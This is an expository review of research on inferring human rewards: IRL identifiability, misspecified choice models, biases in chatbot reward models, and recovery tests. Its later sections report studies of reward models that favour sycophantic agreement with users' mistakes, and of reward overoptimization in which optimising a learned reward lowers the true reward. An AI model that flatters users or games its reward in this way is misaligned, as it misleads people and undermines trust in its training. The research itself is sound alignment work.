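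These worst cases show that a badly wrong function can fit the behaviour, but not that an algorithm will learn it. An algorithm biased towards simple functions would probably learn the grid reward that gives 1 for all three squares, and would be unlikely to arrive at −90 and 110 for the gym. Skalse and Abate accept that such a bias can help if the true reward is likely to be simple. But the algorithm's design, rather than the observed behaviour, then determines which of the equivalent functions it learns.

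### Watching people in several environments

Observations from a different environment can remove these ambiguities, but more observations of the same kind cannot. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers an observer who can place a person in any environment and see what she does. The number of environments the observer needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

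An observer usually has to work with the environments people are already in. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) worked out when two experts are enough to determine the reward, assuming that both have the same reward function and follow the maximum-causal-entropy model. One expert's behaviour leaves a number undetermined for every state, called the state's potential. If two experts have different environments or discount factors, the same reward has to fit the behaviour of both. Each action in each state gives an equation, and the unknowns are the values of every state to each expert. If these equations leave only one unknown free, they determine the reward up to a constant.

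Suppose a second woman has the same tastes as the first but a discount factor of 0.5. From how often each woman goes to the gym, the observer works out that the gym route beats the direct one by 1 for the first woman and loses by 3 for the second:

r(home to gym) + 0.9 × r(gym to work) − r(home to work) = 1

r(home to gym) + 0.5 × r(gym to work) − r(home to work) = −3

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.4 × r(gym to work) = 4, so the step from the gym to work is worth 10, and the observer can reject the shaped function. The other two rewards remain unknown individually, but going to the gym must be worth 8 less than going straight to work. With these two values, the observer can predict the choice at any discount factor.

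This calculation is more sensitive to error when the two experts have similar discount factors, which is another case of sloppiness. If the factors were 0.90 and 0.89, the observer would have to divide by 0.01 instead of 0.4, and an error of 0.1 in the estimated preferences would become an error of 10 in the reward. Rolland and colleagues warn of a related problem: when researchers have to estimate where actions lead, small errors can change the conclusion about whether the reward is identifiable.

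Some ambiguities remain no matter how many experts are observed. If nobody can influence some part of the environment, such as the weather or the stock market, behaviour cannot reveal whether people value it. Extra reward on rainy days, for example, would not change what anyone does. This ambiguity is harmless unless the AI system can change the weather. Assuming that the reward depends only on a short list of known features reduces the number of unknowns, but people may care about a feature missing from the list.

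### When the choice model is also unknown

So far the observer has known how people turn rewards into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all her biases. The observer knows her behaviour in every situation and must infer both. Their argument, applied to the woman who walks to the station through the park, has five steps.

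1. Any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. She may love the park and choose well, or hate the park and choose badly.
2. Some of the pairs that fit are absurd but easy to describe. In one, she wants nothing and follows a fixed script. In another, she wants only to do what the script says, and does it. In a third, she wants to avoid what the script says, and always does what she least wants.
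3. Since every pair has to generate her behaviour, no pair can be much simpler than the simplest description of that behaviour. The absurd pairs consist of this description and a few extra instructions, so they are about as simple as a pair can be.
4. Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves her behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the description. Simplicity therefore cannot distinguish what she wants from its opposite.
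5. The pair that people would recognise as correct is more complicated, because it also specifies which of her choices are mistakes. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A correct pair has to specify how strong this bias is, and why it affects chocolate more than wine.

They conclude that an observer who prefers the simplest explanation, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can produce, will not find the right reward function. Taking the program's running time into account doesn't help. If the observer cannot rule out any reward function, then whatever an AI system does on her behalf, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as it possibly could.

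The first four steps are convincing, provided the programming language is reasonable. The fifth, which Armstrong and Mindermann present as a conjecture, is weaker. They give good reasons to think the correct pair is complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too. If the brain contains something like goals and a planner, the shortest program for a person's behaviour might include them, and the correct pair would then be among the simplest. The fourth step is a problem even if the conjecture is false, because a pair and its reverse predict the same choices in every environment, so observing more behaviour can't change the odds between them.

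### Where the missing assumptions could come from

People constantly judge what others want, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions about what counts as rational, which they do not get from observation alone. An AI system would need some of the same assumptions to infer what people want. Psychologists who run bandit experiments likewise assume that players want points, which rules out the possibility that a player is trying to lose and failing.

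Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, considers how many such assumptions a system would need. In his optimistic scenario, people label a few examples of biases and preferences, and the system can then make sense of everything people have written about psychology. In his pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences are too entangled for a few examples to separate. An irrelevant number can influence what people will pay, for example, and he thinks this influence is formally very similar to a taste. Which scenario is closer to the truth is an empirical question that he does not settle.

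Researchers could also learn the planner from tasks where they know the reward, then use it to infer the reward in tasks where they don't. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues tried learning the planner and the reward in separate steps in 2019 and ran into significant practical difficulties. The approach assumes that people choose in the same way in both kinds of task. Eckstein and colleagues found that people's fitted parameters in one learning game predicted little about their parameters in another, which casts doubt on this assumption.

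Other kinds of evidence may help. In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. For example, people give less weight to the future when they act than when they say what they want. Differences between the two may therefore expose a bias, but a bias that affects both equally would remain hidden.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider looking at how a person reached a decision. In their example, Alice has a strong poker hand and decides to call. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the better hand. Different calculations lead her to the same action. To use this evidence, the observer would have to know what the quantities in her calculation stand for, which is much harder with a brain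 than with a computer program.

### What comparisons leave open

Reward models for chatbots learn from raters' picks between two answers. *ResponseRank* (2025) explains that, under the Bradley-Terry formula, these picks determine scores only up to a constant, and only among answers connected by a chain of comparisons. If raters compare poems only with poems and programs only with programs, a neural network will still score both, but the picks contain no information about whether a good poem should score higher than a good program.

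Raters may also pick an answer for reasons unrelated to how good it is. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) adds two influences to the formula, attention and a default:

log-odds of picking A over B = attention × (r(A) − r(B)) + default

Suppose raters pick the longer of two answers 73% of the time, which is a log-odds of 1. If attention (the weight on the difference in reward) is 1, the longer answer could be better by 1 with no default (a bias unrelated to reward), equally good with a default of 1 in favour of length, or worse by 1 with a default of 2. If the default can differ from pair to pair, any set of rewards fits any set of picks. Even without defaults, if attention can differ from pair to pair, the picks show only which answer in each pair is better, not by how much.

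More picks, a larger reward model or a prior over rewards cannot solve this problem on their own, because all of these explanations give the observed picks the same likelihood. Developers have to restrict the defaults or measure them separately. They can measure a preference for whichever answer comes first by swapping the order. A preference for length is harder to separate from quality, because lengthening an answer also changes its content.

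Differences between raters cause further ambiguity. Suppose 80% of raters prefer answer A by 1 and the other 20% prefer B by 6. The first group picks A 73% of the time and the second almost never does, so A wins about 59% of comparisons. A would win just as often if every rater preferred it by 0.34. Averaged across raters, however, B is better by 0.4 in the first case, while A is better in the second. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes the general point that different rewards can produce the same win rates but different total welfare.

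Picks reveal the strength of a preference only up to a point. Someone who prefers one answer to another by 6 units of reward already picks it nearly every time, so doubling that preference hardly changes the data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) uses this to construct a series of populations in which each answer's average reward stays the same while the picks get closer and closer to coin tosses. Most raters in these populations are nearly indifferent, and a few have very strong preferences. No algorithm that uses only the picks can therefore reliably rank answers by average reward.

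Sometimes there may be no scores to recover. If a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) shows that Bradley-Terry training picks the scores whose predictions come closest to the data. Here it would give all three answers the same score, just as it would if the raters had no preferences.

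Asking raters different questions can resolve some of these ambiguities. An even split between two answers may mean that half the raters prefer each one, or that all of them are indifferent and had to pick. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies when data can distinguish these cases. Letting raters declare a tie is an obvious way to identify indifference. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports that Chidambaram and colleagues argue for collecting preferences over three answers instead of two, or other richer feedback, when groups of raters have different preferences.

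*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each answer an average reward and a spread, which represents how much judgements of it vary. Comparisons alone cannot determine either, because shifting all the averages by the same amount, or scaling all the averages and spreads by the same factor, leaves every pick equally likely. The paper therefore proposes asking raters whether each answer, judged on its own, meets two fixed standards. Suppose "acceptable" means a reward above 0 and "good" means a reward above 1. If 50% of judgements rate an answer good, its average must be 1. If 84% rate it acceptable, then 0 is one standard deviation below the average, so the spread is also 1. This works only if raters understand the two standards in the same way.

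Knowing each rater's group would also help, since developers could then estimate each group's rewards separately. But they could still recover only β times those rewards from the group's picks. The 20% who seem to prefer B by 6 may care a great deal about the answer, or they may care no more than the others and choose more consistently. Adding up rewards across people requires assuming one or the other.

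## Reward inference with a wrong model of the human

An annotator compares two chatbot answers. Answer B is worth 0.5 more to her than answer A, so under the Bradley-Terry formula she would pick A 38% of the time. But A is longer, and her bias towards longer answers adds 1.0 to the log-odds that she picks it. The log-odds are then −0.5 + 1.0 = 0.5, so she picks A 62% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model trained on her picks scores A 0.5 above B.

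The rater's habit of favouring longer answers distorts the inferred reward, as perseveration distorted the parameter estimates in the bandit games. If the habit adds the same amount to an answer's appeal for every extra word, the reward network can reproduce it exactly by scoring longer answers higher. The network will then predict her picks as well as any model could, so neither collecting more comparisons nor checking the fit would expose the error.

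If the habit were weaker and added only 0.3, the inferred reward would still be higher for B, but by 0.2 instead of 0.5. The size of the error in the inferred reward therefore depends on how wrong the choice model is, and researchers disagree about how closely the two are related.

### Small errors in the choice model

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measure the error in the choice model by its divergence from the person's true choice rule, which is the average amount by which one choice shifts the log likelihood ratio towards the true rule. (For the slow and fast learners after two wins, it was just under 0.006.) They measure the error in the reward by the squared distance between its true and inferred parameters.

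Their first result is pessimistic. For any environment with a continuous range of actions, any assumed choice model and any set of observed actions, there is a possible person whose choices diverge arbitrarily little from the model, but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible. The observed actions are also the ones this person is most likely to take.

In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. She prefers low numbers if her reward parameter θ is near 0 and high numbers if it is near 1. The observer assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational, which is true except when θ is below 0.001. She then greatly overvalues a tiny interval around one number, which makes her a billion times more likely to pick from it. If that number is 1 and she picks it, the observer infers that θ is about 1 when it is about 0.

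The divergence stays small because the interval is narrow. If the interval covers the top trillionth of the range, the divergence is about 0.01. But the person then picks a number from that interval only about six times in 10,000, so an observer would hardly ever see data consisting of such picks. Hong and colleagues also consider the case unlikely in practice, because the construction places the person's quirk exactly on the actions in the data.

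Their second result gives a condition that excludes such quirks, called strong log-concavity. As the reward parameter changes, the log-probability of every action has to follow a curve that bends downwards everywhere, by at least some amount c. An action that has become less attractive as θ rises cannot then become more attractive again. If the person and the assumed model both meet this condition, then on average over data sets

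squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence

The divergence is an average over the situations the person encounters. Improving the choice model lowers this limit on the error. But the condition can fail even in simple cases. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid on which going up is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when θ is between 4 and 6.

An error within the limit can still put the wrong answer first, as it does for the annotator with the length habit. She meets the condition if the rewards of two answers never differ by more than 1. Her picks diverge from the Bradley-Terry formula by 0.12, and c is about 0.1, so the squared error can be at most 2.3. The actual squared error is 1.

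Hong and colleagues also derive limits on the divergence for particular biases, such as undervaluing the future, but these are very loose. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, an assumed discount factor of 0.98 and a true one of 0.97, the limit is 500. Their experiments are better evidence that small errors usually do little damage.

### Experiments with simulated and human biases

The researchers set the true reward in all of these experiments, so they knew what it was. The first experiment used three grids of 8 by 4 squares. A simulated person could head for a goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer square worth 1, while avoiding lava. On 30% of moves, she went in a direction she had not chosen. The observer knew everything except the value of the goal, and chose an estimate from 64 candidates between 1 and 4.

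Some simulated people underestimated how often their moves would go astray, so they took too many risks to reach the goal. Others undervalued the future and settled too readily for the stopping point. Hong and colleagues calculated the choice frequencies exactly instead of sampling them, so any error came from the choice model rather than limited data. Small divergences between the assumed and actual choice models led to small errors in the inferred value of the goal, and these errors grew less than proportionally with the divergence.

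The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer inferred the pad's horizontal position from 10,000 observations. Some simulated pilots misjudged how strongly their engines pushed, and others were still learning to fly.

In the human test, ten people played a version with simpler controls. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate the ten players and treated it as the true model of human behaviour. They then changed the observer's choice model step by step from a near-perfect pilot to the imitation program, and the error in the inferred position fell as the model improved.

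These results are encouraging but narrow. The observer inferred only one number in each experiment, so an error in one reward could not offset an error in another, as happens with α and β. The human test also used a program that imitated ten people, pooled. The best observer had an exact model of that program, but no observer will have an exact model of a real person.

### Worst cases

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors in the choice model still allow a correct reward to be inferred when data are unlimited. They count an inferred reward as correct if it has the same best policies as the true reward or, under a stricter standard, if it ranks all policies in the same order.

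| Assumed choice model | Best policies come out right if | Whole ranking comes out right if |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | In every situation, the person takes the best action most often | The person is Boltzmann-rational with a different β |
| Optimal | No error is safe | No error is safe |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | The person follows the same model with a different bonus for unpredictability |

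The Boltzmann model is the most robust to errors about the human. If a woman is careful at work and careless at home, her β differs between the two, but the observer still learns which policies are best for her. It may rank the other policies wrongly, because the model assumes the same β in both places. With the annotator who has the length habit, the observer does not learn even the best policies, because she picks the worse answer more often than the better one.

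None of the three models is safe if the observer has the wrong discount factor or is wrong about where actions lead. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that, however small the error in the discount factor, the STARC distance between the inferred and true rewards can be at least 0.5, on a scale where 1 means opposite preferences. In their earlier paper, Skalse and Abate had expected a slightly wrong discount factor to give roughly the right policies.

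The ambiguity in the gym example causes this. If the woman's discount factor is 0.9 but the observer assumes 0.89, the observer may infer rewards that explain her behaviour at 0.89 but would make going straight to work the better choice at her true discount factor of 0.9.

Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous choice model, including Boltzmann rationality, is safe against arbitrarily small changes in behaviour. If β is 1 and a person prefers one option by 0.01, she picks it 50.25% of the time, compared with 49.75% if she preferred the other option by the same amount. A change of half a percentage point in her behaviour would therefore reverse the inferred preference.

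### Why the two analyses sound so different

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a large error. The table applies both measures to a choice between two options.

| Case | True difference in reward | Inferred difference | Squared error | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly indifferent person | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.0004 | 1 |
| Observer assumes twice the true β | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
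| Annotator with the length habit | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The first case is a trivial error under Hong and colleagues' measure but the worst possible one under STARC, which ignores the size of the rewards. A nearly indifferent person loses little if an AI system gets this one choice wrong. But squared error is a poor guide to whether a reward function is safe to maximise. In the second case, the inferred reward is half the true one, yet it leads to exactly the same decisions.

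The two analyses also consider different situations. Hong and colleagues' reassuring result is an average over data sets, whereas Skalse and Abate ask whether any pair of reward functions could produce a large error. Hong and colleagues also assume that only one reward function best fits the data, which excludes the gym example. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is false in most real cases, and that Hong and colleagues leave it unclear when log-concavity holds.

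Both sets of results can be correct. If the observer already knows most of the reward function, a better choice model will probably improve the estimate of the rest. If almost any reward function is possible, even a tiny error about the discount factor or where actions lead can make the estimate badly wrong. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards may remove some of the worst cases, as long as the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward. Neither analysis shows how often serious errors occur with real people and realistic restrictions.

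### Learning the bias along with the reward

Since the assumed choice model is bound to be wrong, researchers have tried to learn it from the same data as the reward. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, relying on biases carrying over between similar tasks, but Hong and colleagues report that the group found it difficult to learn the model without prior knowledge. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument helps explain why, since reversing both the reward and the planner leaves behaviour unchanged in every task.

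Researchers have inferred rewards more accurately when they assumed what kind of bias people have and learned the details. In 2018, Siddharth Reddy and colleagues assumed that people act sensibly on mistaken beliefs about what their actions do. Learning those beliefs from behaviour made the inferred rewards more accurate. In 2021, Lawrence Chan and colleagues found that an observer who knows the type of irrationality can learn more about rewards from an irrational person than from an optimal one.

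Correcting for the length habit can backfire if the habit differs in strength between the comparisons used to measure it and the one being corrected. Suppose developers give annotators pairs of equally good answers and find that they pick the longer one 73% of the time, which means the habit adds 1.0 to the log-odds. Subtracting 1.0 from the log-odds of 0.5 in the original comparison gives −0.5, which correctly puts B ahead if the habit was equally strong there. But if the annotators were more careful in that comparison and the habit added only 0.3, A would really be better by 0.2, and the correction would turn a correct ranking into a wrong one.

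### Teaching people the reward

Researchers can measure the error directly by teaching people a reward function and then trying to recover it from their choices. They have used this method to test what people look at when they compare two short clips of behaviour. In a driving game, for example, the reward function subtracts 1 point for each move, adds 1 for a coin and adds 50 for reaching the goal.

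Suppose the goal is ten moves away. In one clip, the driver goes three moves in the wrong direction and collects a coin, for a total of −2. In the other, she goes three moves towards the goal, for a total of −3. The usual choice model applies the Boltzmann rule to these totals, called partial returns, and predicts that people will prefer the first clip 73% of the time. A rival model uses regret, which is how many points the driver loses compared with making the best available moves. She loses 5 points in the first clip and none in the second, so this model predicts that people will prefer the second clip 99% of the time.

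*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that the regret model described people's choices better than the partial return model and led to better learned rewards. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case where people choose by regret but the algorithm assumes partial return. The algorithm can then fit their choices by giving every best move a reward of 0 and every other move a penalty for the return it loses. In a navigation task, those penalties depend on the current best route to the goal, so they could mislead an AI system if a road closed.

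In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people fit the model instead of changing the model to fit people. They taught participants the rewards in a delivery game and then had them compare clips. In the first experiment, 39 people also saw each clip's partial return, 43 saw its regret and 42, the control group, saw neither. Showing either quantity brought people's choices closer to the model based on it. Rewards learned from those choices also led to near-optimal driving more often than rewards learned from the control group's choices, except with the largest samples under the partial-return model, where the control group did equally well.

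Real annotators cannot see such figures, because nobody has the true reward to calculate them from. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore trained ten people to judge by partial return and ten to judge by regret. Both groups' choices again moved closer to the model they had learned, but only regret training improved the learned rewards. Those learned from the partial-return group did comparatively poorly. Training people to follow the assumed choice model is not always enough to improve the learned reward. This may be because partial return can fail to identify the best behaviour even with unlimited data from people who follow it perfectly, as the 2022 paper proves.

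Partial-return training in one game carried over when participants judged clips from another, but regret training did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that participants were tired, since regret is harder to work out. They also note that the choice between these models makes little difference when annotators compare single answers from a chatbot. It would matter more for long conversations or tasks with many steps.

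### Biases in reward models for chatbots

Nobody knows the true reward behind a real annotator's choices, so researchers have to simulate the annotator to measure the error exactly. *ABC-Align* (2026) sets up a test in which answers have 20 features, the true reward is a weighted sum of them, and a biased teacher uses different weights. The vector of true weights has a typical length of about 4.5. If the difference between the two sets of weights has a length of 1, the teacher's preferences contradict the true reward on about 7% of pairs. If it has a length of 4.5, they do so on about 25%. A reward model that learned only from the teacher would inherit these mistakes.

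*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* also uses a simulation with a known true reward, to compare Bradley-Terry with a richer choice model. The richer model, trained with extra ratings against two fixed standards, was best at both predicting preferences and recovering the true rewards. But the simulated answers had both an average reward and a spread, as the richer model assumes, so the test favoured that model and does not show that real annotators choose the way it describes.

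*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) adds a known bias to real data. The researchers put the phrase "Yes, you are right." at the start of some training answers, 40% of them in one setting. The standard Bradley-Terry model was generally the least accurate of the methods compared, especially when many answers contained the phrase. The researchers did not know the full true reward, only the bias they had added.

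For factual questions, researchers can at least check whether a reward model prefers correct answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average.

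Shapira and colleagues also work out when biased picks would cause this. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the annotators' picks, the reward favours agreement whenever the average log-odds of picking an agreeing reply over a correction are above zero. An agreeing reply can therefore be favoured over most corrections and still score below their average. For example, if it beats nine corrections 55% of the time each but a tenth only 5% of the time, the average log-odds are −0.11.

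Training can turn a small difference in score into a large change in behaviour. Suppose a chatbot has two possible replies, one that agrees with a user's mistake and one that corrects it. It agrees 20% of the time before training, and the agreeing reply scores 0.5 higher. Under the standard training objective, it would agree 40% of the time at an optimisation strength of 2 and 75% at a strength of 5. Shapira and colleagues tested the direction of this effect by having a language model write several replies and keeping the one with the highest score. Generating more replies made the chosen one more likely to agree with the mistake on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less likely on the others.

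This is good evidence that the reward models are wrong about facts, but weaker evidence that the annotators caused these errors. The researchers did not know the annotators' true rewards or trace the errors back to the annotators' choices. A reward model may also favour agreement because it cannot distinguish correct replies from incorrect ones.

Language models used as annotators can introduce the same bias. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the language model Gemma compared answers using Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which discourages sycophancy. The researchers then fitted a reward model that scores answers as a weighted sum of criteria, and sycophancy received a positive weight. The true reward was unknown, but this weight contradicted the constitution. The researchers also fitted a version in which undesirable behaviour cannot raise the score.

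A bias is harder to identify when human judgement is the only standard. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) links reward models' excessive preference for flattery, wordiness and vagueness to patterns in their training data. It measures the excess by comparing the models' preferences with people's, so it cannot detect a bias that both share.

Length is the most difficult case, because a longer answer is sometimes better. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a way to remove length bias but concedes that people's real preferences may depend on length. Some users ask for more detail. *Cheems* (2025), a paper on building Chinese reward models, found that human annotators favoured the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large. The order of the answers did not significantly affect their choices, whereas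 GPT-4o tended to favour the second. Neither paper had a true reward against which to measure how much of the preference for length was a mistake.

### When removing one bias strengthens another

Developers often try to correct a known bias directly, for instance by subtracting points for length. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty of 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens (word fragments). Its answers became shorter, as intended, but also more overconfident, and it answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty was responsible. The researchers measured factual accuracy, not the true reward.

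Corrections can even strengthen a bias they are meant to reduce, or one they should leave unchanged. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), the correlation used to measure length bias in one reward model rose from 0.37 to 0.44 after correction. For other models, the change was not significant.

Lamparth and colleagues examined 30 published works on reducing bias and found that none gave enough evidence that it had removed a bias without strengthening another or lowering the true reward. They also prove that no score on a fixed set of test answers can provide this evidence, even if researchers know the true reward of every answer. A reward model that has replaced a preference for length with one for confidence may score as well on the test as an unbiased one. The two differ when training leads the language model to produce answers unlike those in the test, so researchers also need to measure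 the reward model's error on the answers the language model gives after training.

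## Which checks reward learning should adopt

The case for borrowing psychology's checks has four steps:

1. Cognitive modellers and reward-learning researchers both infer something hidden through an assumed model of how people choose.
2. Cognitive models have predicted choices well while their parameters were wrong.
3. Developers train AI systems to maximise the learned reward, which leads to behaviour unlike the choices the reward came from.
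4. Researchers should therefore check that a method can recover known rewards before they train anything with it.

Ordinary recovery tests missed the worst errors in the cognitive models, such as mistaking a habit for a learning bias, and they would miss the same kind of error in reward learning. Besides running these tests, researchers need to simulate people who do not follow the assumed choice model.

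### Experiments with a known reward

Reward-learning researchers already run a version of the ordinary test, so the argument does not rest on analogy alone. In a planted-reward test, they generate artificial choices from a known reward function, learn a reward from those choices, and compare the two. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) applied this test to language models to find out how far a developer can optimize a chatbot for the learned reward before it scores worse on the known one.

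Human comparisons were too expensive for this experiment, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the annotator and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, the one with the higher gold score was labelled as better. Gao and colleagues held out a tenth of the pairs and trained much smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of them. They then optimised against each small model, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which means generating n answers and keeping the one the small model scores highest.

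As optimisation went on, the true reward rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, it followed a simple formula:

gain in true reward = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the choice of answers has moved from the original chatbot's. It is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n. The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and β is not the inverse temperature here. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak comes at d = 2.5, or n of about 1,400. The answer with the highest learned score among 60,000 would then be worse, on average, than the one with the highest learned score among 1,400. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested its predictions up to 60,000.

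If a learned score were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing answers with higher scores would always raise the true reward, though by less than the increase in score. The fall in true reward is therefore evidence of a different kind of error, such as one that is worse among the highest-scoring answers.

Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty acted like stopping early and did not measurably improve the true reward at a given distance, though they warn that this may depend on the settings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall with methods that train the chatbot directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Collecting fresh feedback and retraining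 the reward model slows the decline, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), but each round helps less than the one before. The third step of the argument is therefore well supported, at least where another model supplies the true reward.

### Whether more data would solve the problem

Sloppiness shrinks as data accumulate, so a developer with a huge data set might expect to avoid recovery failures. More data did help Gao and colleagues' reward models, which learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons and improved steadily beyond that.

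But the improvement is slow. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they found the highest true reward that best-of-n sampling reached, with n up to 8,192. This peak grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million multiplies √(log M) by only 1.4, while √M grows 32-fold. For the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99% of the variation in the peaks, log M did almost as well, and √M explained 80%. The pattern persisted when the simulated annotator followed the Bradley-Terry formula, which changed about a third of the labels.

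Some of this slowness does not come from errors in the reward model. If rewards are normally distributed, even someone who knew the true reward would gain only in proportion to about √(log n) by taking the best of n answers. So although the result shows that extra comparisons help little even when the annotators have no systematic bias, it does not show that learned rewards stay wrong as data grow. If annotators habitually favour longer answers, extra comparisons will not correct that error.

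### Prediction, training and description

Another objection is that a reward model is a tool for predicting people's choices or training a good chatbot, so it doesn't need to describe a mind. Skalse and Abate accept a similar argument for IRL when the aim is to imitate a skill.

However, a model that is better at predicting choices can be worse for training a chatbot. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compares two kinds of language model that judge which of two stories is better. One kind answers immediately, and the other reasons first. Both were measured against a larger "gold" model trained on Reddit votes. On stories written by people, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often at every size tested. But when the judges supplied preferences for training a story-writing model, the immediate judges produced the better writer, as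 rated by the gold model, in seven of eight matched settings. With judge and writer both at 4 billion parameters, the writer trained by the immediate judge peaked at a rating of 961, while the one trained by the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and had dropped to 501 by the end of training.

Reasoning may not be the cause, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. The gold model also gives immediate verdicts and was trained by the same method as the immediate judges, so it may share some of their quirks. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. The experiment does show that a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons does not reliably predict how the writer it trains will perform.

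A developer who cares only about the chatbot therefore still needs a test in which the true reward is known, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the chatbot improved. Because of the objection, the test should be scored on the resulting behaviour as well as on the learned reward. The reward still matters when the AI system will act somewhere new. Hong and colleagues measured errors in the reward itself because some environments amplify small differences between the learned and true rewards, and a researcher may not know in advance where the system will act.

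### Networks without meaningful parameters

Recovery tests compare parameters, but for neural networks researchers can compare the scores the networks give to answers instead. Comparing weights would be pointless because a network has billions of them, none of which means anything alone, and two networks with completely different weights can score every answer identically.

Comparisons of planted and learned rewards first have to remove differences in level and scale, as STARC does. For example, if the planted rewards of three answers to a prompt are 3, 2 and 1 and the learned scores are 12, 10 and 8, recovery is perfect.

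Xu and Ji (2026) do much the same in *Reinforcement Learning Measurement Model*, which estimates how consistently people choose good moves in a puzzle. Their model learns one set of action values for everybody and a separate inverse temperature for each person. Because choices determine only the product of the two, Xu and Ji centre the values within each situation and divide them all by one common factor, so the gaps between action values keep their relative sizes across situations. In simulations of peg solitaire, this model recovered each person's parameter more accurately than an older one that computed a separate set of values for every candidate level of ability.

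### Recovery tests on models of human behaviour

Simulated annotators who follow the standard assumptions are a best case. Skalse and Abate note observable differences between human data and data generated from those assumptions, so a method that recovers rewards from such simulations may still fail with people. Passing the test is therefore only weak evidence for a method, but the test is still worth running because a method that cannot recover a reward under ideal conditions should not be used under worse ones. Researchers can also simulate annotators who depart from the assumptions.

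Whether an algorithm recovers a planted reward can depend on the details of the task and the method. In *Interactive cognitive maps support flexible behavior under threat*, Wise, Charpentier and colleagues (2023) had 150 people watch a monster move around a virtual world and judge what it wanted. The researchers had made the monster prefer one of three things: trees, red ground or the player's robot. They also tested several IRL algorithms on the monster's moves, which amounts to a small planted-reward test. A standard maximum-entropy algorithm could not infer the preference accurately. Wise and colleagues suggest this was because too few squares contained any of the three things. The algorithm also had no way to handle a robot that kept moving. A method that checked candidate preferences against each move did much better.

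They also ran model recovery, simulating 150 data sets from each IRL model and repeating the comparison on random subsets of 50 to check whether the result was stable. These models describe how a participant works out what the monster wants, so distinguishing them would not show that anyone can recover the participant's own rewards.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) came closer to that question in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*. They inferred rewards from how 52 people crossed a simulated road and how 47 people overtook cars on a simulated highway. Their model also estimates how far ahead each person plans and how this changes with the situation. It predicted held-out moves better than a standard method. In the road-crossing game, its top prediction was correct 65% of the time, compared with 55% for the standard method.

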